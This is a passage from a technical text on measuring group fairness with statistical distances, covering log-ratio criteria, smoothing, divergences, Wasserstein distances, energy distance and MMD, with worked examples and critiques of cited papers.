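D∞(P, Q) = the maximum, over all outcomes, of log( max{ P(outcome)/Q(outcome), Q(outcome)/P(outcome) } ).

For the scholarship, the distance is log 2, or .69, because one group's rate is twice the other's. For rates of 51% and 50%, it is .02. R and A are also log 2 apart, since band 5 holds 10% of R and 5% of A. R and B are infinitely far apart, because 10% divided by zero is infinite.

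Dwork and colleagues, who give this formula, use it to compare the treatment of two individuals, but it applies equally to groups. They also show that a limit on the log-ratio limits total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−D∞(P, Q)).

To see why, call the log-ratio ε and let S be the set of outcomes that are more probable under P than under Q. Each outcome in S is at least e^−ε times as probable under Q as under P, so Q(S) ≥ e^−ε P(S). The total variation, P(S) − Q(S), is therefore at most (1 − e^−ε) P(S), which is at most 1 − e^−ε because P(S) ≤ 1. For example, if no outcome is more than 1.25 times as likely in one group as in the other, the total variation is at most .20. A small total variation does not guarantee a small log-ratio, as group B shows.

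The same formula defines differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without exposing the people in it. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, the maximum log-ratio between the distributions of its answers is at most ε. When ε is small, someone who sees an answer learns very little about whether any one person's record was included.

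Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, carried this idea over to groups. Their criterion, differential fairness, requires

e^−ε ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε

for every outcome y and every pair of groups, where the groups are all the combinations of attributes such as race and gender. They describe it as an extension of the 80% rule to several attributes and outcomes. It limits what an outcome reveals about the person who got it. Once we know the outcome, the odds that the person belongs to group i rather than group j change by a factor of at most e^ε. Total variation does not guarantee this, as the earlier case of band 5 showed. The odds there were 2 to 1 in favor of R, which is exactly what a log-ratio of log 2 allows.

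The criterion also limits the ratio between groups' average benefits. If every outcome has a nonnegative value, one group's average value is at most e^ε times another's, because that limit holds for each term in the average. With a tolerance of ε = log 3, white men could still be three times as likely as white women to get a loan.

One of their examples shows why the criterion should cover every outcome. An employer hires applicants who score above 10.5 on a test. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 10 in one group and 12 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The employer hires 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, a ratio of about 3. But it rejects 69% of the first group and 7% of the second, a ratio of 10.35, so ε is 2.337. Comparing only the hiring rates would show a much smaller disparity.

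A rule that is differentially fair within every department of a university need not be differentially fair at the same ε for the university as a whole. Foulds and colleagues claim that it is, even when the pooled figures reverse the departmental ones. But in the earlier example of junior and senior staff, ε is zero within each grade and log 2 overall. The claim is true if the groups are spread over the departments in the same proportions.

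### Small groups and small probabilities

People often recommend ratios to protect minorities, but protecting minorities involves two different problems. One is that a group may be small. Foulds and colleagues criticize an earlier criterion, statistical parity subgroup fairness, which multiplies each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Suppose a decision favors 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its weighted gap is .175, but if it is 5%, the weighted gap is .033. The log-ratio is log 8, or 2.08, in both cases, but the unweighted difference also stays the same, at .70. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the weight would also protect small groups, and they prefer ratios for their legal, privacy and economic interpretations.

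The other problem is that an outcome may be rare, and the ratio itself matters only for this problem. In *Achieving Fair Treatment in Algorithmic Classification*, Morgan and Pass imagine a rule for weapons searches that searches 1% of minorities at random and nobody else. The total variation is .01, while the log-ratio is infinite. The example shows that when an outcome is rare, the difference can be tiny even if the discrimination is blatant. Morgan and Pass present it as an argument about under-represented groups, but the numbers are the same however large the minority is.

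Morgan and Pass add that a maximum over outcomes always measures the largest disparity, so many outcomes with little disparity cannot dilute it.

### Empty cells and smoothing

The drawback of this protection is that a single cell that is empty in only one group makes the distance infinite, as it can with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a small group, a cell may easily be empty by chance. An outcome that neither group receives doesn't increase the distance, since Morgan and Pass count it as a distance of zero.

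The usual remedy is smoothing. Foulds and colleagues estimate the probability of an outcome as

(people in the group with that outcome + α) ÷ (people in the group + α × number of possible outcomes).

This is like adding α imaginary people to every band, and it corresponds to a Dirichlet prior in Bayesian statistics. No estimate can then be zero, but the distance depends heavily on sample size. With α = 1 and the running example's distributions, the distance between R and B is .69 for groups of ten people, 2.40 for groups of a hundred and 4.62 for groups of a thousand.

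The rise makes some sense, because an empty top band means far more in a group of a thousand than in a group of ten. But smoothing pulls small groups toward equality, so an employer with few members of a minority will tend to look better than one with many. The distance also depends on α. For groups of a hundred, reducing α from 1 to .1 raises the distance from 2.40 to 4.62.

Foulds and colleagues warn that their estimates can be unstable, even with smoothing, when a classifier puts nearly everyone in the same class. As an alternative, they average the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of counting its decisions. The two methods can give very different results, because groups with similar average probabilities can still receive different decisions. On the Adult census data, they compared a classifier trained normally with one trained with a penalty for differential unfairness. The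 penalty cut ε from 1.65 to 0.43 when measured with predicted probabilities, but only from 2.12 to 1.60 when measured with actual decisions, and it lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. An ε of 1.60 means that some outcome was still about five times as likely in one group as in another.

When data is sparse, a better approach may be to estimate each group's outcomes using data from other groups as well. In the talk slides for *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds (2019) proposes predicting outcomes from people's attributes with a statistical model, so that the estimate for, say, Black women also draws on data about other women and other Black people. In tests on census data, such models predicted outcomes better than raw frequencies did, especially when there was little data.

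Morgan and Pass instead add a small amount of random noise to the decisions. This raises the smallest actual probabilities, not just the estimates of them, but it means that some people get a random decision.

### Should a criterion use differences or ratios?

The objection to additive distances is that they permit severe relative disadvantage whenever the outcome is rare. Weapons searches, dismissals and elite scholarships are rare but matter a great deal to the people affected, and a tolerance of .10 is far too large for any of them. Lowering it to .005 would rule out the disparity in scholarships, but it would also prohibit a rate of 51% for one group and 50% for another.

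Defenders of differences can reply that ratios are unstable. Foulds and colleagues give an example in which a university considers four groups of applicants, divided by gender and race. It admits 81 of 87 applicants from the most successful group and 55 of 80 from the least successful. The log-ratio of the admission rates is only .30, but the rejection rates are 7% and 31%, with a log-ratio of 1.51. The distance is the larger of the two log-ratios. Only six people were rejected from the most successful group, and if the university had admitted three of them, the distance would have risen to 2.20, while total variation would have risen only from .24 to .28.

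Recent work on intersecting groups supports this reply. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that estimates for minority subgroups can have extremely high variance even when the whole dataset is large, and that ignoring the error leads to both false alarms and missed harms. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) similarly criticizes a measure that takes the ratio between the best- and worst-treated subgroups, because it requires a figure for every subgroup and many have little data. Small samples affect differences too, but miscounting one person can change a ratio with a tiny denominator much more than it can change a difference.

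A limit on ratios can also rule out gaps that hardly anyone would care about. At a tolerance of log 1.25, rates of 50% and 40% pass, but rates of 1.3% and 1% fail. In groups of a thousand, the criterion would accept a difference of 100 people and reject a difference of three. That is surely absurd if the outcome is a free coffee, but it may not be if the outcome is a wrongful arrest.

A regulator could combine the two by borrowing a relaxed form of differential privacy, which requires P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ for every set of outcomes S, and the same with P and Q swapped. With e^ε = 1.25 and δ = .02, rates of 1.3% and 1% pass, and so do 50% and 40%, while R and B fail because .10 is more than .02. But the weapons search also passes, because its rate of 1% is below δ. Any additive allowance permits a group to be completely excluded from outcomes with probabilities below that allowance, so δ has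 to be smaller than the probability of the rarest outcome the regulator cares about. It may be simpler to name the few rare outcomes that matter, apply a ratio to those where there are enough cases, and use a difference for everything else.

### Measures from information theory

Several measures fall between these extremes. They give more weight to a gap in a rare outcome than total variation does, but most stay finite when a cell is empty.

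Mutual information is the average amount that a person's outcome tells us about their group:

I = the sum, over all outcomes y and groups s, of p(y, s) × log( p(y, s) / (p(y) p(s)) ).

Here p(y, s) is the share of the population that is in group s and has outcome y. If outcomes are independent of group, p(y, s) equals p(y) p(s), so every logarithm is zero and parity holds. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) defines approximate parity as a limit of ε on this quantity. In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues used the same quantity as a training penalty in a method called the prejudice remover. Agarwal and colleagues note that this work offered no statistical guarantees.

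*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, for its symmetry and ease of interpretation. For several groups, it takes the form

JS = the sum, over all groups s, of (share of the population in s) × KL(outcomes in s, outcomes overall).

When each group is weighted by its share of the population, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the groups' outcome distributions equals the mutual information between outcome and group. If we write p(y, s) as the group's share times the probability of y within the group, the two sums match term by term. The familiar two-group version weights the groups equally, so it equals the mutual information in a population where the groups are the same size. Choosing between the two measures therefore means deciding whether group size should count.

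The divergence between R and B is .043 with equal weights but .013 if B is a tenth of the staff. The maximum divergence, reached when the two groups never receive the same outcome, also falls, from log 2 (about .69) for equal groups to .33 for a minority of 10%. A fixed tolerance therefore permits larger differences in outcomes when the minority is small.

Other papers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence directly, despite its asymmetry. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) uses it to compare groups' distributions of predicted mortality and predicted time to the next offer in a decision-support tool for surgeons.

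The chi-squared divergence squares each gap and divides by a probability:

χ²(P, Q) = the sum, over all outcomes, of (P(outcome) − Q(outcome))² / Q(outcome).

To measure parity, we can compute it from each group to the overall distribution and average the results by group size. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, call this average the exponential Rényi mutual information and use it as the penalty in their training method, FERMI. They write it as

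the sum, over all outcomes y and groups s, of p(y, s)² / (p(y) p(s)), minus 1.

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, and dividing gives more weight to rare outcomes. For equal numbers of R and A, the measure is .018. Band 5 contributes nearly half of that, although its gap is .05, the same as in bands 1, 2 and 3. The measure is .067 both for R and B and for R and D, again with equal numbers. B's exclusion from the top band therefore counts as much as D's 20-point shift between two common bands, whereas under total variation D is twice as far from R as B is. Under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, B is slightly farther from R than D is, at .043 compared with .034.

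The Rényi divergence connects these measures to the log-ratio. It has an adjustable order, α:

D_α(P, Q) = log( the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome)^α × Q(outcome)^(1−α) ) ÷ (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2, it is log(1 + χ²), which explains the name that Lowy and colleagues use. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of P to Q. From R to A, it is .038 near order 1, .080 at order 2, .44 at order 10 and .69 in the limit. A higher order gives more weight to the outcome with the largest ratio. At orders of 1 and above, the divergence from R to B is infinite, for the same reason as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, unless we compare each group with the overall distribution. The Rényi divergence is more common as a privacy measure than as a fairness measure. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025)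 uses it to measure a classifier's privacy and sets a separate tolerance, ρ, on the disparity between groups' predictions.

### Choosing among them

A newer proposal shows how much these weightings can differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, asked what makes a good training penalty and settled on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. For a list of outcomes it is

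CS(P, Q) = −log( (ΣPQ)² / (ΣP² × ΣQ²) ),

where each sum runs over all outcomes. They prove that it never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence when both distributions are normal, and they count this in its favor as a tighter bound. But a smaller measure does not give a stronger guarantee. If CS is always the smaller of the two, a model can meet a tolerance on CS and still exceed it on Kullback-Leibler. The inequality also need not hold for other distributions, and Liu and colleagues stress that they assume normality only for the comparison. Between R and D, CS is .33 while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is .14.

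The table gives five measures for four pairs of acceptance rates, with two equally large groups.

| Rates | Total variation | Maximum log-ratio | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-squared (to the overall distribution) | Cauchy-Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 50% | .01 | .02 | .00005 | .0001 | .0004 |
| 2% and 1% | .01 | .69 | .0009 | .0017 | .0001 |
| 10% and 0% | .10 | Infinite | .036 | .053 | .012 |
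| 50% and 25% | .25 | .69 | .034 | .067 | .22 |

Chi-squared is 17 times as large for the scholarship as for rates of 51% and 50%, so it responds to relative disadvantage. But it doesn't solve the rare-outcome problem, since a tolerance strict enough to exclude the scholarship would also exclude any gap of more than about four points between rates near 50%. Cauchy-Schwarz makes the scholarship the smallest disparity in the table, because it multiplies probabilities together and rare outcomes therefore contribute almost nothing. That may be harmless for a penalty on scores, but Cauchy-Schwarz would be a poor criterion for a scarce benefit.

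In their experiments on four tabular datasets and one of images, Liu and colleagues report that their penalty consistently reduced demographic disparity while keeping accuracy competitive. Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, had compared a whole family of penalties and found no consistent winner. All of their measures have the form

the sum, over all outcomes, of Q(outcome) × f( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) )

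for some convex function f. Total variation uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|, chi-squared uses (t − 1)², and other choices give the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences. On the Adult data, the choice made no significant difference with a single two-valued attribute such as gender. It did matter when they combined gender with race and trained on batches of eight people at a time. They conclude that developers can treat the choice as a setting to tune by trial on held-out data.

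This is reasonable advice for a penalty, but it gives no basis for choosing a criterion. To decide which penalty worked best, Baharlouei and colleagues measured the largest gap between any two groups' acceptance rates, so they had already chosen an additive criterion. Lowy and colleagues also reported their results as a largest gap in probability, because that measure is widely used. They trained with chi-squared, though, partly because they could estimate its gradient without bias from small batches. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) later adopted chi-squared for similar reasons.

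A penalty on one measure can still guarantee a limit on another. Lowy and colleagues show that their averaged chi-squared measure is an upper bound on mutual information and several other common measures. For two equally large groups, total variation is at most the square root of this measure, so keeping the measure below .01 keeps total variation below .10. If one group is only 10% of the population, the same limit only guarantees that total variation is below .17. Someone who trains with such a penalty therefore needs to convert the tolerance for the actual group sizes or compute the chosen distance after training.

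## Distances that count how far apart outcomes lie

An employee who gets a 1 instead of a 5 loses much more than one who gets a 4 instead of a 5, but total variation counts the two shortfalls alike. Wasserstein distances weight each shortfall by its size. They measure how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one group's outcome distribution into the other's.

### Moving people between bands

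To turn R's distribution into A's, the employer has to take five people in every hundred out of band 3 and five out of band 5, and put five into band 1 and five into band 2. It could move the people in band 3 down to band 2 and those in band 5 down to band 1. The moves then add up to 5 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 25 bands per hundred people, or .25 of a band per person. It could also send band 3 to band 1 and band 5 to band 2, and the total would again be 5 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 25. A wasteful plan, in which some people go up while others come down past them, would cost more. The distance W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

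W1(P, Q) = the minimum, over all plans h, of the sum over x and y of h(x, y) × |x − y|.

Here h(x, y) is the share of people who go from outcome x to outcome y. The shares leaving each x must add up to P(x), and the shares arriving at each y must add up to Q(y). Computer scientists often call the distance "earthmover distance" because it can be pictured as shoveling one heap of earth into the shape of another.

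When outcomes have an order, we only need to look at the borders between bands instead of searching through plans. Band 1 contains 10% of people in R and 15% in A, so at least 5% must cross the border between bands 1 and 2. The same reasoning applies at every border.

| Border between bands | R below it | A below it | Share that must cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | .10 | .15 | .05 |
| 2 and 3 | .30 | .40 | .10 |
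| 3 and 4 | .70 | .75 | .05 |
| 4 and 5 | .90 | .95 | .05 |

Each crossing is a move of one band, so no plan can cost less than .05 + .10 + .05 + .05 = .25, and the plans above cost exactly that. In general, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions:

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt.

We can also measure the same area sideways, rank by rank. If q_P(u) is the outcome at rank u in group P, then

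W1(P, Q) = ∫ |q_P(u) − q_Q(u)| du, for u from 0 to 1.

A's rating is one band below R's at the ranks from 10% to 15%, 30% to 40%, 70% to 75% and 90% to 95%. Those ranks make up a quarter of the group, and the ratings are equal at every other rank, so the average gap is again .25.

A does no better than R at any rank, so W1 equals the difference in mean ratings, 3 − 2.75. When each group does better at some ranks, W1 is larger than the difference in means. C is one band below R at 5% of ranks and one band above it at another 5%, so the means are equal but W1 is .10. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) splits the distance into the part that favors one group and the part that favors the other. For C each part is .05, while for A the whole .25 favors R. The split is worth reporting because the distance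 alone does not show which group is worse off.

W1 is also an integral probability metric, whose family consists of every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of the outcome. If the employer pays a bonus that differs by at most $1,000 between neighboring bands, the average bonuses in R and A can differ by at most $250. Rychener and colleagues interpret the functions in this family as people's utilities. Suppose someone had to judge the employer before being born, without knowing their group, abilities or tastes. A tolerance of ε on W1 means that their expected satisfaction would differ by at most ε between the groups, whatever their tastes turn out to be within this family.

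### Many small gaps or a few large ones

Suppose a model predicts salaries for three groups. At every rank, the second group's prediction is $1,000 below the first's. The third group matches the first at 99% of ranks, but its top 1% get $100,000 less. Both are $1,000 from the first group in W1, because W1 is an average and gaps can trade off against each other dollar for dollar. Other Wasserstein distances raise the gaps to a power p before averaging:

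W_p(P, Q) = ( ∫ |q_P(u) − q_Q(u)|^p du )^(1/p).

W2 is the root-mean-square gap, which is $1,000 for the second group and $10,000 for the third. As p grows, the distance depends more on the largest gap. In the limit, W-infinity is the largest gap at any rank, which is $1,000 for the second group and $100,000 for the third. W1 is never larger than W2, which is never larger than W-infinity. Wang and colleagues study all three as tolerances for regression models, and each leads to a different correction of the predictions.

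W-infinity suits someone who wants a guarantee at every rank, for example that predictions at the same rank in two groups never differ by more than $2,000. It is nearly useless on a coarse scale. In the running example, all four comparison groups are exactly one band from R in W-infinity, so a tolerance below 1 requires exact parity and a tolerance of 1 allows all four.

That result holds for group B even though a tenth of its people are in band 1 instead of band 5. Moving that tenth down four bands gives an average move of .40 bands, but so does moving four tenths of the group down one band each, which produces the same distribution. W1 is therefore the same under both plans. W2 squares each move, so it is computed from the second plan, which gives √.40, or .63, instead of √1.6, or 1.26. A Wasserstein distance thus always reflects the mildest way a disparity could have arisen. If the employer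 had moved a tenth of B from the top band to the bottom, no comparison of outcome distributions would reveal it, because four tenths of the group dropping one band each would produce the same numbers. Large moves appear only when few people are in the middle bands. For example, if everyone in a reference group were in band 5 and a tenth of another group were in band 1, W-infinity would be 4.

### The average over all cut-offs

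For a score between 0 and 1, W1 has an especially simple meaning. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, considered a classifier that accepts everyone whose score is above a cut-off τ, and supposed that τ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They proved that

W1(S₁, S₂) = the average over τ of |P(S₁ > τ) − P(S₂ > τ)|,

where S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the two groups. The proof takes two lines. The gap in acceptance rates at τ is the vertical gap between the cumulative distribution functions at τ, and the area between two curves over an interval of length 1 is their average gap. If we place the five bands at 0, .25, .50, .75 and 1, W1 between R and A becomes .0625, which is the average of the four gaps in the table above.

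Jiang and colleagues add a third quantity equal to the other two, the expected share of decisions that change when one group's scores are moved to match the other's with as little total movement as possible. If someone's score moves from .6 to .7, the decision changes only when the cut-off lies between the two scores, which has a probability of .1. Averaged over everyone, this probability is W1. W1 therefore measures both the disparity and the share of decisions that must change to remove it.

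Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, extend the result to scores with any finite range by dividing W1 by the length of the range. They also use the distance to compare groups among people with the same true outcome, and others have since done the same. *findr* (2026), a credit-scoring method, penalizes W1 between groups' scores. Depending on the criterion, it compares the scores of all applicants, of defaulters and non-defaulters separately, or of non-defaulters only.

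In *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) define a rule as satisfying "ε-approximate" strong demographic parity if the gap in acceptance rates, averaged over uniformly distributed cut-offs, is at most ε. For scores between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to W1 ≤ ε. Their scores are probabilities of receiving a treatment, and their test also requires the average benefit to stay above a chosen level.

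As they write it, the formula applies each group's rule to the same population of characteristics, not to the group's own members. If a lender's rule depends only on income, the formula gives 0 even when one group is much poorer and gets far fewer loans. Measuring demographic parity requires computing each group's acceptance rate among its own members, as Jiang and colleagues do.

An average can also hide a large gap at a particular cut-off. In Han's example, one group has scores of .4, .4, .4, .4 and .9, and everyone in the other scores .5. At cut-offs between .4 and .5, the acceptance rates are 20% and 100%, a gap of .80 over a tenth of the range. Between .5 and .9, they are 20% and 0, a gap of .20 over four tenths. The average gap, W1, is therefore .08 + .08 = .16, but a firm that sets its cut-off at .45 produces a gap five times as large.

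A tolerance on W1 limits how common such cut-offs are. If the average gap is at most ε, then at most a share ε/g of the range can have a gap of g or more. With a tolerance of .02, at most a fifth of the cut-offs can have a gap of 10 points or more. This limit is useful if nobody knows which cut-off will apply, but it helps little if every lender uses the same one and it falls in that fifth.

### Dollars, log dollars and ranks

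Suppose half of a reference group earn $36,000 and half earn $160,000. In group X, the lower half earn $30,000 instead. In group Y, the upper half earn $150,000 instead. Measured in dollars, the W1 distance from the reference group is $3,000 for X and $5,000 for Y, so X passes a tolerance of $4,000 and Y fails. Economists often use the logarithm of pay, so that equal percentage differences count equally. On that scale the distances are .091 for X and .032 for Y, so X fails a tolerance of .05 and Y passes.

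Both calculations use the same pay figures and differ only in the weight they give each cut-off. In dollars, every dollar of the pay range counts the same, while in log dollars, a dollar near $30,000 counts five times as much as one near $150,000. In terms of Rychener's utilities, the comparison on the log scale must also satisfy people for whom an extra dollar matters five times as much at the lower salary. Whoever picks the scale therefore makes an ethical judgment, perhaps without noticing, about whether it is worse to take $6,000 from someone on $36,000 or $10,000 from someone on $160,000.

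When we number the bands 1 to 5, we already assume how far apart they are, because all steps between bands are then equal. On that scale, C is .10 from R and D is .20. If we instead measure the bands by the raises they earned in an earlier example, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 percent, the step from band 4 to band 5 is worth seven percentage points. C's distance becomes .05 × 1 + .05 × 7 = .40 of a point, so C is now farther from R than D is. D's distance is still .20, because D differs from R only across the border between bands 2 and 3, where the step is one point.

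Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, warn that a dishonest firm could exploit this by stretching the parts of a scale where the groups differ little and shrinking the parts where they differ a lot. With the bands evenly spaced from 0 to 1, D is .05 from R. If the employer relabels band 2 as .49 and band 3 as .51, the distance falls to .004, though every employee keeps the same place in the ranking. Honest firms face the problem too, since they can report the output of a logistic regression as probabilities or as log-odds. The two rank applicants identically and will probably lead to the same decisions, but they give different values of W1.

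They fix this by weighting each cut-off by how many people in the whole population have a score there. This is equivalent to replacing every score with its rank in the population and then computing W1. The result is the expected gap in acceptance rates between the groups if we pick a person at random and accept everyone who ranks higher. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same.

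Miroshnikov and colleagues hold instead that a fairness distance should change when the scale changes, because the size of a gap matters as well as its direction. A measure of income inequality between two groups should shrink toward zero as the difference in their earnings does. The rank version does not. If everyone in one group earns $50,000 and everyone in an equally large group earns $50,001, it equals .50, the highest value it can take for two groups of equal size.

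The choice between original units and ranks depends mostly on what the number is for. If people receive the number itself, such as pay or the length of a sentence, its units are meaningful and converting to ranks discards them. Ranks are the better choice when the number only puts people in order for a later decision, because its units then reflect arbitrary choices in the software. Risk-based pricing, where a credit score sets each customer's interest rate, falls between these cases, and it makes sense to convert the scores into interest rates before measuring any distance.

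Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, give a formula that covers both positions:

distance = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| μ(dt),

where μ spreads a total weight of 1 over the cut-offs. Equal weights on a scale from 0 to 1 give W1, and weights that follow the population's scores give the rank version. A lender that knows roughly where its cut-off will fall can concentrate the weight there, and Franks and Miroshnikov point out that businesses usually do have such knowledge.

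However, a distance with all its weight on one cut-off does not measure differences at the others. Suppose the employer plans to use its ratings only to pay bonuses to bands 4 and 5, so it puts all the weight on the border between bands 3 and 4. D is then at distance 0 from R, which is correct for bonuses. But if the employer later decides to dismiss everyone in bands 1 and 2, it will dismiss 50% of D and 30% of R. Anyone who uses this formula as a criterion should therefore give some weight to every cut-off that could plausibly come into use.

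### Outcomes with no natural order

Some outcomes have no order, so cumulative distribution functions and ranks are not defined for them. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 such outcomes, market segments with names like "White Picket Fences", which a bank used to decide which credit card to show.

The definition of W1 in terms of moves still works if we replace |x − y| with a table of distances between outcomes. Suppose a firm assigns trainees to accounts, the warehouse or deliveries. The shares are (.5, .3, .2) in one group, (.3, .5, .2) in a second and (.5, .1, .4) in a third. In the firm's table, accounts is 1 from each of the other two jobs, and the warehouse and deliveries are .3 apart. The second group is then .20 from the first, because a fifth of its members would have to move between accounts and the warehouse. The third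 is only .06 from the first, because the fifth who would have to move would switch between two similar jobs. With many outcomes, linear programming finds the plan that minimizes the average distance moved. If every two different outcomes are 1 apart, the distance between groups is total variation.

Someone has to choose the distances in the table, and there is seldom an obvious way to do it. Warehouse work and deliveries would be close together if the distances were based on pay, but far apart if they were based on the risk of a road accident. If the table satisfies the axioms of a metric, so does the resulting distance between distributions, but this is a weak check on whether the numbers make sense. When nobody can justify the entries, treating all different outcomes as equally far apart at least prevents the firm from choosing a table that makes its own disparities look small.

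### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Two other distances compare people in pairs. Draw one person at random from R and one from A, and their ratings will differ by 1.22 bands on average. Two people from R differ by 1.20 on average, and two from A by 1.205. If the groups had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal. The energy distance is twice the first average minus the other two:

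energy(P, Q) = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are outcomes of random people from P, Y and Y′ are outcomes of random people from Q, and E denotes the average. For R and A it is 2.44 − 1.20 − 1.205 = .035.

For outcomes on a line, the energy distance is twice the Cramér distance, so only its square root is a metric. The squared gaps between the cumulative distribution functions of R and A are .0025, .01, .0025 and .0025. They add up to .0175, half the energy distance of .035. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total. B has a gap of .10 at all four borders and D has a gap of .20 at one, so B is twice as far from R as D is in W1, but both have an energy distance of .08 from R.

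The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, has the same form, but it starts from similarity instead of difference. A kernel K(x, y) is a function that says how similar two outcomes are. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E K(X, X′) + E K(Y, Y′) − 2 E K(X, Y).

MMD is large when people's outcomes resemble those of their own group more than those of the other. Like W1, MMD is an integral probability metric, and its family consists of functions smooth in a sense the kernel defines. The energy distance belongs to the same class because it is twice the squared MMD for a kernel built from the distance |x − y|. Rychener and colleagues recommend both for training because small random batches give unbiased estimates of them.

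The kernel decides which differences count. With K(x, y) = xy, MMD is exactly the difference in means, and R and C are at distance 0. A popular choice that avoids this is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, y) = exp( −(x − y)² / 2σ² ),

with which MMD is zero only for equal distributions. Its bandwidth, σ, sets how far apart two outcomes can be and still count as similar. The table gives MMD from R, with σ measured in bands.

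| Bandwidth σ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .10 | .14 | .10 | .28 |
| 1 | .10 | .14 | .07 | .18 |
| 10 | .025 | .039 | .003 | .020 |

At a bandwidth of a tenth of a band, no two different ratings count as similar, so MMD ignores the order of the bands. At ten bands, all ratings look nearly the same, and MMD is close to the difference in means divided by σ. Because C and R have the same mean, the MMD between them is then almost zero, but not exactly zero. It would fall within any realistic tolerance, and sampling noise would hide it in a sample of ordinary size. Only the bandwidth in the middle row makes a move of one band count less than a move of four and still distinguishes C from R.

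*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) gives a formula that explains the pattern. A characteristic function breaks a distribution down into waves of different frequencies, and the squared MMD is a sum of the squared gaps between the two groups' waves, weighted by the kernel. A wide Gaussian kernel puts nearly all the weight on the slowest waves, which capture broad shifts up or down the scale, and almost none on the faster ones, which capture the shape. The paper also warns that MMD gives no provable guarantee of fairness unless it is exactly zero. This is true for a cut-off applied to a continuous score. If everyone in one group scores .499 and everyone in the other scores .501, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is tiny, as is W1, but a cut-off of .5 separates the groups completely. The warning is too broad for averages of smooth functions, because a limit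 on MMD also limits how much those averages can differ between groups.

Experiments differ on how much the choice of kernel matters. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes using Expectation of Integral Probability Metrics* (2025) varied both the kernel and its scale in an MMD penalty and found little effect on the results. *FairSplit* ran a similar test with its own kernel-based penalty on photographs of celebrities. Every Gaussian bandwidth from 2 to 10 cut the gap in decision rates by 53% to 65% compared with ordinary training. A Laplacian kernel, which falls off more sharply around zero, cut it by only 33% at the same penalty strength.

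But these are tests of penalties, and a developer can strengthen a weak penalty until the gap closes. A criterion has a fixed tolerance, so it can't be adjusted in this way. In the table, all four groups fail a tolerance of .05 at a bandwidth of 1 and pass it at a bandwidth of 10. A regulator that used MMD would have to fix the kernel, the bandwidth and the units of the outcome along with the tolerance, and would find it hard to explain any of them to the people affected. The energy distance seems safer for a criterion because it needs no bandwidth, and a change from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies every group's distance by the same factor.

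### How far apart the groups themselves are

All the distances so far compare outcomes. Dwork and colleagues used the earthmover distance on people instead, to find out when fair treatment of individuals produces parity between groups. They assume a distance d(x, y) that says how different two people are for the task at hand, such as how different their creditworthiness is. A rule gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it treats individuals fairly if

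TV(outcome probabilities of x, outcome probabilities of y) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

Similar people must therefore have similar chances. Let bias(S, T) be the largest gap in acceptance rates between groups S and T that any rule of this kind can produce, and let d_EM(S, T) be the earthmover distance between the groups. To compute it, pair off the members of S with those of T so that the average d between partners is as small as possible. The theorem has two parts:

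- if d is a metric, bias(S, T) ≤ d_EM(S, T);
- if, in addition, no two people are more than 1 apart, bias(S, T) = d_EM(S, T).

The inequality follows from the pairing. Partners x and y have acceptance probabilities that differ by at most d(x, y), so the groups' average probabilities differ by at most the average of d over the pairs. To prove the equality, Dwork and colleagues use linear programming duality to find a function on people whose averages over the two groups differ by exactly d_EM. When no two people are more than 1 apart, its values can lie between 0 and 1, so they can serve as acceptance probabilities. With more than two outcomes, the total variation between the groups still cannot exceed the same bound, so considering only two outcomes loses no generality.

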